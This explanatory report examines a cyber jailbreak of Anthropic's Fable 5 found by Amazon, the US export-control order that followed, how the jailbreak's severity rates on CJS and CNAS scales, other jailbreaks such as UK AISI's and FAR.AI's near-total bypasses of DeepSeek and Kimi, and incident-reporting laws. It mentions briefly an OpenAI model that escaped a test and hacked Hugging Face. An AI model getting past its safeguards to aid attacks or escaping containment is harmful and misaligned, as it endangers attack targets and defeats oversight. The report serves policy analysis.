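In another test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 24 code files, each containing a known vulnerability. The attacker got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, but never to produce a working exploit.

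Anthropic also reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than the one it made in June. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, is easy to discover and use, and gives a large capability gain. A universal jailbreak that only UK AISI knew how to perform might not be critical, because few attackers could obtain it.

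### Scoring the finding

The table's ratings for Amazon's finding are estimates based on public accounts, not official scores. They apply to the original safeguards, before Anthropic added the new classifier.

| Scale and axis | Evidence | Estimate | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | Other models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero | Whether the technique works on harder flaws or full exploits |
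| CJS: breadth | It worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Low to middling | Which types of flaw it covers |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but people had to process the output | Middling | How much skill the manual steps took |
| CJS: discoverability | A few companies knew it on 12 June; it was public by 15 June | Middling, then maximum | Whether attackers had already found it |
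| CNAS: universality | It worked on several requests in one field | Low to middling | Whether it works on other cyber tasks |
| CNAS: depth | People carried out the steps between answers | Low to middling | Whether it works when the model acts as an agent |
| CNAS: unlocks | Other models already provided the same help | Lowest level | The same as for capability gain |
| CNAS: diffusion | The wording of the request became public within three days | Low, then highest level | How many people tried it |

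Under CJS, scoring stops if a jailbreak provides no capability gain. The reported cases showed none, so the finding is CJS-0, or informational. CNAS has no such rule, so an official using its axes would see both that anyone could copy the jailbreak and that it gave them no new capability.

Two of the estimates are less favourable to Anthropic than its description of the jailbreak as "narrow" suggests. The technique unblocked a single kind of work, but people could use it on many programs, and CJS counts distinct targets as well as distinct tasks. The technique may also have been easy to find from the start. CJS gives its maximum discoverability score to methods so obvious they might as well be public, and many programmers could have found this one by accident.

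Moussouris's defence of the model would also have raised some of the scores. She published the wording of the request, which moved the technique to the top of the scale for discoverability and diffusion. Anthropic also lists the lack of a fix as a reason to raise a CJS rating, and this would have applied if she had been right that nobody could fix the jailbreak.

These points matter only if the capability gain is above zero. If the technique let Fable 5 find flaws slightly beyond the reach of other public models, the gain might score only 1, given how close Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are at finding flaws. But the assessor would then have to count the other three axes, which would contribute most of the total because the request is already public and easy to use. A small difference in what the model found could therefore make the finding low or medium in severity.

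If the technique also unlocked full exploits of the kind Mythos 5 can write, the gap between 88.4% and 8.8% in the Firefox test would justify a capability gain score near the maximum of 4. With a public and fairly simple method, that score would probably make the finding CJS-3 (high), and it might reach CJS-4 if the technique worked on many kinds of attack. On the CNAS axes, the rating for unlocks would rise from the lowest level to near the highest, while the rating for diffusion would already be at the highest.

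The finding therefore moves from informational to serious if we assume that a request for repairs could lead to working exploits that other models can't write. Trajectory Labs' later results make this unlikely, but they come from a different model and nobody had them in June. The direct test would have been to give the original Fable 5 some of the Firefox flaws that Opus 4.8 usually fails to exploit, use Amazon's technique, and see how far it got. CAISI had access to the safeguards and could have tried this, but Anthropic's account of CAISI's work doesn't mention such a test.

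## Why did one jailbreak bring an emergency order when others did not?

The US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, in the cases Amazon reported, gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. In the same year, testers found much broader jailbreaks of other leading models and a more worrying one of Fable 5. CNAS describes the June order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model, so no earlier jailbreak had led to such an order.

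### The other cases

In April 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak got the model to answer every malicious cyber request in the test, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final setup blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had verified, but this does not show whether it blocked the one UK AISI found.

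GPT-5.5 was already good at hacking. In one of ten attempts it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. CAISI had also tested the model's cyber abilities before launch. OpenAI disclosed the jailbreak in a public document, so US officials could learn about it without a tip-off.

In the same week as Amazon's report, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, posting screenshots of answers on several sensitive subjects and what Pliny said was the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after refusing, a weakness of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers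 that guard the most dangerous subjects. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no bypass that produced dangerous content.

In that reply, Anthropic said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. As Anthropic described it, Amazon's finding wasn't a jailbreak by that definition either. Three weeks later, Anthropic was using a broader definition that counts a bypass as a minor jailbreak even if it reaches only harmless answers.

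FAR.AI's two tests of Chinese models produced the highest success rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but *Security Stress Test* reports that three simple attacks each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every field. The attacks took from about 15 minutes to about two and a half hours of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. In November, FAR.AI got a similar result with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) reports that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack.

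The government did intervene in the case of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, though in a different way. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's safety documentation shows that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These worked on long agentic tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits.

| Model | Who found the jailbreak | Breadth | Developer's response | Government's response |
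|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Amazon | One kind of security work | Disputed its importance; later trained a new classifier | US export controls, lifted after 18 days |
| Fable 5, before release | UK AISI | Offensive cyber questions and some agentic steps | Disclosed it and released the model | US officials did not object to the release |
| Fable 5 | Pliny the Liberator | Several subjects, by Pliny's account | Denied that it was a jailbreak of its safety systems | None known; press accounts trace the order to Amazon |
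| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Every malicious cyber request tested | Updated the safeguards; UK AISI couldn't verify the result | UK AISI kept working with OpenAI; no US export controls |
| GPT-5.6, before release | UK AISI | Universal within cyber | Blocked the reported attacks | US request for a limited release, based on the model's power |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | No known response; downloaded copies can't be patched | No US export controls in the weeks after the test |
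| Kimi K3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Every field tested | No known response; had removed hacking data from training before release | UK AISI tested its hacking ability; no restriction known |

If breadth or success rate had determined the response, Amazon's finding would have been among the last to bring an order.

### The power of the model

The day after the order, an administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. Any model that reached that level would have to go through the administration, the official said, so that the government could first harden its national security systems.

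The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports this. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told the outlet that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had restricted two very capable models from rival companies within two weeks, and nobody cited a jailbreak as the reason for the second restriction.

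Another OpenAI release is harder to explain. On 22 June, while Anthropic still couldn't give any foreign national access to Mythos 5, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, and announced more partnerships with organisations in countries including Canada, Japan and Germany. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that the model scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above Mythos 5. The White House didn't respond to Axios' questions about the model.

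But even Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Mythos 5's big advantage was in writing working exploits, so similar CyberGym scores don't make the two models equally dangerous. Officials may have treated the models differently for that reason, but there is no public evidence that they made the comparison.

Fable 5 was just as powerful on 9 June, when Anthropic released it without objection from the government, as on 12 June, so the model's power can't explain the timing either. Officials presumably thought the safeguards were good enough at first, then lost confidence in them. Yet on launch day Anthropic had disclosed UK AISI's jailbreak of the same model, which went further towards a real attack than anything in the public accounts of Amazon's work.

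### Who raised the alarm

The two Fable 5 findings differ most obviously in how they reached the US government. UK AISI gave its results to the developer as part of agreed testing, and they appeared in a long technical document. Amazon's chief executive took his company's finding to the Treasury Secretary. PBS reported that President Trump agreed with the concern before his team imposed the controls.

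Amazon had a chief executive who could get a cabinet member on the phone, which UK AISI and FAR.AI did not. Its warning may also have seemed more alarming because it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and so had a financial reason to stay quiet. Technical credibility alone doesn't explain the different response. UK AISI is a government body that specialises in such tests, and officials had at least as much reason to trust it as Amazon. FAR.AI also has a good reputation.

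Pliny had a large audience but no comparable access. Hall nevertheless names Pliny's viral post as the immediate cause of the order. That conflicts with press accounts, which trace the order to Amazon. It also conflicts with the administration's description of its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", a phrase officials would be unlikely to use for a pseudonymous jailbreaker. The post may have added to a general impression that Fable 5 was easy to break, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

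Amazon's access is the best-supported explanation for why the government acted that Friday. It doesn't explain why officials chose such a drastic measure, since they could have responded to the same call by asking CAISI to spend a few days testing the finding.

### Anthropic's warnings and the word "minor"

Anthropic had told officials for months that Mythos was unusually dangerous, and David Sacks used this against the company after the order. A company can warn about a model and then argue, without contradicting itself, that one particular bypass exposed little of the model's power. But that argument is hard to make on a phone call to people who have only recently taken in the warning.

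Anthropic's warnings about Mythos gave officials a standard for comparison. They spoke of the bar that Mythos set and of "Mythos-like" capability when discussing other companies' models. Anthropic might have avoided the order by describing Mythos in milder terms, but that is a guess. OpenAI used milder terms for GPT-5.6. It wrote in the model's safety documentation that its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but the administration still asked for a limited release.

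In a public statement, Anthropic called what it had seen either benign or "minor findings that provide no Mythos-specific uplift". Its public use of "minor" cannot have caused the order, because the company published the statement after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived. But Dario Amodei had already made much the same argument to officials by phone that day.

The argument seems to have hurt Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. CNAS likewise wrote that the order came when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. The anonymous source had an interest in blaming the company. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything. Still,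 both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that it had not done so by the time the letter came.

The severity label mattered, but hardly as a measurement. Anthropic offered it as a reason to leave the model online. Officials had no agreed scale to check it against and apparently took it as a sign that the company wasn't worried enough. They would have had reason to doubt even a correct rating, because it came from the company that stood to lose most from a shutdown. A rating from CAISI might have persuaded both sides more, but there is no public record of one from before the order.

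OpenAI avoided a formal order, and its cooperation seems to have helped. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model", but the company accepted it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and officials had been able to preview what GPT-5.6 could do.

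The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic. OpenAI only had to delay a product that most customers hadn't yet used, for what Altman expected to be a couple of weeks, and it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Anthropic had only hours to decide, and its product was already on sale. *Research leading to US restrictions on Anthropic models wasn’t a jailbreak* quotes Anthropic's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding.

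### Earlier conflict with the administration

Some commentators think the jailbreak was a pretext. Slashdot's *The US Government's Anthropic Models Ban Was Never About an AI Jailbreak* summarises a TechCrunch article by Zack Whittaker, who attributed the order mainly to "personality differences" between the company and the administration.

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was already in conflict with Anthropic when the emergency order came. An administration official told Axios that "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor, and that some colleagues who had wanted to give it a chance were now having doubts. Officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the June executive order on AI security, although that order only set up a voluntary process.

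According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied that the export controls were connected to the earlier disputes, and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and thought the problem easy to resolve. He was defending the administration, so his denial is weak evidence by itself, but later events are consistent with it. The administration lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made promises about future testing. It also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute.

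Those facts make a pure pretext unlikely, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic may still have been less willing to believe its account of the jailbreak and quicker to resort to a legal order. The official's remarks to Axios make this plausible. However, nobody has produced a document or a named witness showing that the old disputes changed the decision. With only one order to study, it is also impossible to tell how officials would have treated a company they liked if it had given the same answers.

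### Models the government could not recall

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline with a letter because Anthropic is an American company that runs the model on its own servers. The department had the same power over GPT-5.5, so a lack of power can't explain why that jailbreak brought no order. DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a government can patch their copies or take them back.

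Until the autumn, officials also had less reason to try. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and NIST published the results. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Officials had documented weak safeguards on a model they considered well behind the leaders, and either fact could explain their restraint.

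The second reason no longer holds because of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Anyone can now download a model that, at least on these tests, has roughly the hacking ability that led the US government to act in June, and can remove any safeguards it has. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, and its new results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same.

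A developer can still make an open-weight model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data, and said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). The cuts had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3. But an attacker would have to train the model further to restore the missing knowledge, whereas a clever prompt can be enough to get past a refusal.

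Governments have put pressure on Moonshot in other ways. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to build its models, which had nothing to do with jailbreaks. In October China proposed export controls of its own, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The Chinese government has direct authority over Moonshot, but even its controls would come too late for weights that are already public.

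The US government could therefore act most forcefully against the developers it could most easily have gotten to fix their models. Fable 5 was also among the best-protected models in FAR.AI's later comparison. A shutdown made some sense while no one else offered the same capability without safeguards, but that was true for only about six months.

### The demand to close every jailbreak

The administration expected developers to find and fix jailbreaks themselves, and in the June negotiations officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

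Experts replied that no developer could meet such a standard. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, said that nobody can fully eliminate jailbreaks from any current model, according to TechDefused. CNAS agreed but added that developers can make attacks much harder. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts on its defences in more than 1,700 hours of work without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. The following month UK AISI developed a stronger attack method, which CNAS thinks made jailbreaks easier to find again.

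It is reasonable to expect developers to search hard for jailbreaks and fix the ones they find. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and that it reproduces, blocks and retests jailbreaks reported by others. UK AISI still found plenty. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

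The administration dropped its limits on GPT-5.6 in early July, about a week after lifting the controls on Fable 5. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the decision was not an approval, because OpenAI didn't need one. Unless officials did not know about UK AISI's results, they accepted the wide release of a Mythos-class model that testers had repeatedly jailbroken and expected to jailbreak again.

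## What do laws and official procedures require when a jailbreak is found?

None of the main AI laws required Amazon or Anthropic to tell a government about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, and they would probably not require it for a similar finding in December either. Most of these laws make developers report harm, but researchers usually find a jailbreak before anyone has used it to hurt people.

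### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), a threshold that only very expensive models reach. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of incident:

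- Someone gets unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of the model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

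A jailbreak is most likely to qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

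Cyber jailbreaks fit this definition badly. Suppose a criminal gang uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware, runs the attack itself and costs a group of hospitals $200 million. The damage is below the threshold and people directed the attack, so the developer would probably have nothing to report. Even if the damage reached $2 billion, the attack might not qualify because the gang directed it. A biological jailbreak fits better because expert-level help is enough, but the developer still wouldn't have to report it until someone had used that help to do harm.

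Only the rule on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed. It concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user usually deceives the model. A lawyer could argue that the rule covers a jailbroken model that disguises its answers to get them past a classifier. The lawyer would still have to show that the catastrophic risk had materially increased, which is hard to do for a narrow jailbreak.

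The deadline falls to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Outside the deception rule, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody has already come to harm, so the 24-hour deadline applies only once that has happened and more people are in danger. Unless the deception rule applies, a jailbreak that is helping someone build a weapon would not trigger the deadline before anyone is harmed.

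SB 53 also has a baseline, but it differs from the one in Anthropic's severity scale, CJS. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form without a "foundation model", its term for a large general-purpose AI model. To show that a risk is excluded, a developer can therefore cite a textbook or a public database of software flaws, but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's main argument in June, that other companies' models could find the same flaws, would not help it under SB 53, though it might help that public databases already listed some of those flaws.

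The developer decides whether an event qualifies. Members of the public, including researchers who think a company has underrated a jailbreak, can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. But the office is required to review only developers' reports, and anyone reporting an incident has to explain why it meets the definition.

Two other parts of SB 53 may matter more for severity ratings, though neither requires developers to report jailbreaks. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework promised to grade jailbreaks on a public scale and fix the worst within a week, the developer would have to do so. The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly described a dangerous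 weapons jailbreak as minor could break this rule even if the jailbreak had hurt nobody.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, in almost the same words, so a harmless jailbreak generally won't trigger New York's law either.

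The main difference is speed, as a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore can't gain time by delaying its own determination. Reports go to a new office, funded by the large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fines alone are a weak deterrent.

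### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

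An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This covers much more than SB 53 does. One death is enough, and it doesn't matter whether a human attacker was in charge, so the ransomware attack on the hospitals could well qualify. A jailbreak that nobody has misused doesn't qualify, because it hasn't led to any of these harms.

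The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

The Code also comes closer than the American laws to covering a jailbreak that has caused no harm. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking, and they send the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update this report if they have good reason to think something, such as a near miss, has seriously undermined the explanation. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could require an update before anyone had used it,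 while a finding like Amazon's probably wouldn't. The provider decides whether an update is needed, and the Code sets no fixed number of days for making it.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself rather than accept the provider's view. It can ask the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can then make any safety commitments the provider offers legally binding.

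### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The closest thing to a federal procedure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Fable 5 restrictions, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and volunteers from industry. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates "scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks the results and prioritises the repairs.

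Section 3 of the order, on AI models, directed agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability and directed the NSA's director to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The tests do not measure how badly a model's safeguards have failed, and the order set no procedure for a jailbreak found after release.

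The last clause of section 3 states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Commerce Department nevertheless required a licence for Fable 5 ten days later. This doesn't formally conflict with the clause, which limits only what section 3 authorises, because the department relied on export control law. But a developer that had read the order would have had little reason to expect a licence requirement.

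Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that a 2023 order by President Biden included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-teaming results, which Trump scrapped on returning to office. That scheme might have given officials more information. The essay argues that shutting down a model after release, without a binding framework or clear process, suggests that the United States will decide such cases one at a time.

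### What the government has set up since

The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build a platform where outsiders can report vulnerabilities found with AI. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities. It coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

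A finding like Amazon's would only partly fit this system. If a jailbroken model found a new software flaw, the researchers could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, which would try to get it fixed. But Gold Eagle's published remit doesn't cover the method they used to get past the model's safeguards. The same Carnegie Mellon institute runs CERT/CC, which already accepts some reports of AI flaws, so adding jailbreaks might not require many new procedures.

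The government's vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, might need more money and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it for the 2027 financial year. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

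The voluntary framework for testing models is harder to assess because the government has kept it private. Officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House in early August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), and it was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders, including most people who find jailbreaks, can't know whether it contains a rule for jailbreaks found after release.

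On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

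Neither CAISI nor its parent agency, NIST, appears to have published a severity scale for jailbreaks or adopted Anthropic's.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does a harmless jailbreak trigger it? | Who judges first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, unless the model deceives its developer | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | As for SB 53 | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
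| EU AI Act and Code | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | No incident report, but possibly an updated risk report | Provider | 2 to 15 days for incidents; no fixed number of days for updates |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | No | Nobody named | None |

Anthropic's promise to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks therefore goes further than any of these rules, though it is voluntary.

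### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several new powers, most of them after an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bills reflect the fact that this was a failure of containment rather than a jailbreak.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. A jailbroken model helping with a cyberattack might fit, since no developer intends that, although a person would still be in control. A finding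 like Amazon's fits poorly because the model hadn't done anything risky yet.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is more relevant. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents, and the department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. This summary comes from *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on Lieu's website. If "dangerous capabilities" included those that a jailbreak unlocks, developers would have to report some jailbreaks before anyone was harmed. They would then need to know how severe a jailbreak must be to require a report. A poorly drafted definition could exclude most jailbreaks or require developers to report too many minor ones for the department to handle.

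The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules on transparency, audits and reporting of potential catastrophic-risk incidents. A developer's duties would depend on its size. Because the bill covers "potential" incidents, it could apply to serious jailbreaks that SB 53 leaves out. Reuters also described a bipartisan House bill that would require security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits, and a proposal by Senator Mark Warner that would require developers to submit the most powerful models to the NSA before release.

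All of these were still proposals in the summer, and there is no sign that Congress has passed any of them since. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### The process that CNAS proposed

In June, CNAS proposed a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive each jailbreak, reproduce it, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. The government would then match its response to the rating.

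CNAS's options for the model itself are patching the jailbreak, making wider corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to users with verified identities, and ending public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure systems that might be hit by attacks the jailbreak makes possible.

Two hypothetical findings show how this could work. In the first, a researcher privately reports that rewording a request gets a model to find simple flaws in source code. In the second, someone posts a prompt on social media that gets a model to write working browser exploits by itself.

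| Step | Low finding | High finding |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A private report, with no sign of use by attackers | A public prompt that anyone can copy |
| Reproduction | Works, but only for one kind of request | Works for many kinds of attack, including long agentic tasks |
| Tests on other models | Several public models find the same flaws without a jailbreak | No other public model can write the exploits |
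| Severity | Low danger, known to few people | Severe danger, known to many |
| Response | The developer patches it on its normal schedule | The developer limits or ends public access until it has a tested fix; officials warn browser makers |
| Publication | Soon after the patch | Officials confirm the problem at once but hold back technical details |

Testing other models matters most, because if several other public models could also write the browser exploits, withdrawing one of them would achieve much less, and officials would do better to concentrate on protecting browsers. The same would be true if the jailbroken model had open weights. Gold Eagle would be useful in both cases, since its main job is to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software.

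CNAS wants a faster response to greater risks but sets no deadlines, and it doesn't explain what should happen to a model during testing. This was the problem on 12 June, when officials wanted Fable 5 offline immediately and Anthropic wanted more time. One answer would be a temporary restriction that ends after, say, 72 hours unless testers confirm a severe finding. Officials could then act on an alarming report before they knew how severe the problem was, and the developer would know when the restriction would end. Testers might feel pressure to find something severe before the time ran out, so the people who imposed the restriction should not also rate the finding.

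CNAS also proposed monthly meetings between CAISI, the NSA and developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The significance of a jailbreak that takes experts six hours to find depends on whether other leading models can be jailbroken that quickly in the same month.

### Who should rate severity?

The developer knows the most about its own model. It can search its logs for earlier uses of a jailbreak, compare the model's answers with those of a version without safeguards, and see which classifier failed. It can also start work within minutes. But it benefits from a low severity rating, and it knows little about what attackers can already do with private tools.

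A government agency has no product to protect and may have intelligence about attackers. CAISI can also test several companies' models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing such a version shows the most that any jailbreak could unlock. CAISI already had a similar arrangement with Anthropic and OpenAI.

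The main argument against a government rater is that it could face political pressure. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's influence over the US centre for AI safety was raising concerns about the centre's independence. The centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office at officials' request. Even without pressure, CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June controls, so a low rating could embarrass its superiors. Classified tests make this worse, because a developer can't effectively challenge a result it isn't allowed to see.

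It is also unclear which part of the government would do the rating. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). CISA, which has long handled software flaws, has no visible role in it, according to Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

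An independent body could avoid both conflicts of interest, and it could publish its reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by "a qualified third party" two days before the June order, so at least one developer supports something similar in principle. The auditors due under the September accord could be a start, but the companies will hire them, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Audits also tend to take weeks, whereas a serious jailbreak may need a rating over a weekend. An outside body would depend on developers for access to their models and logs, and many of the people qualified for the work are already employed by developers or by testing companies that developers pay.

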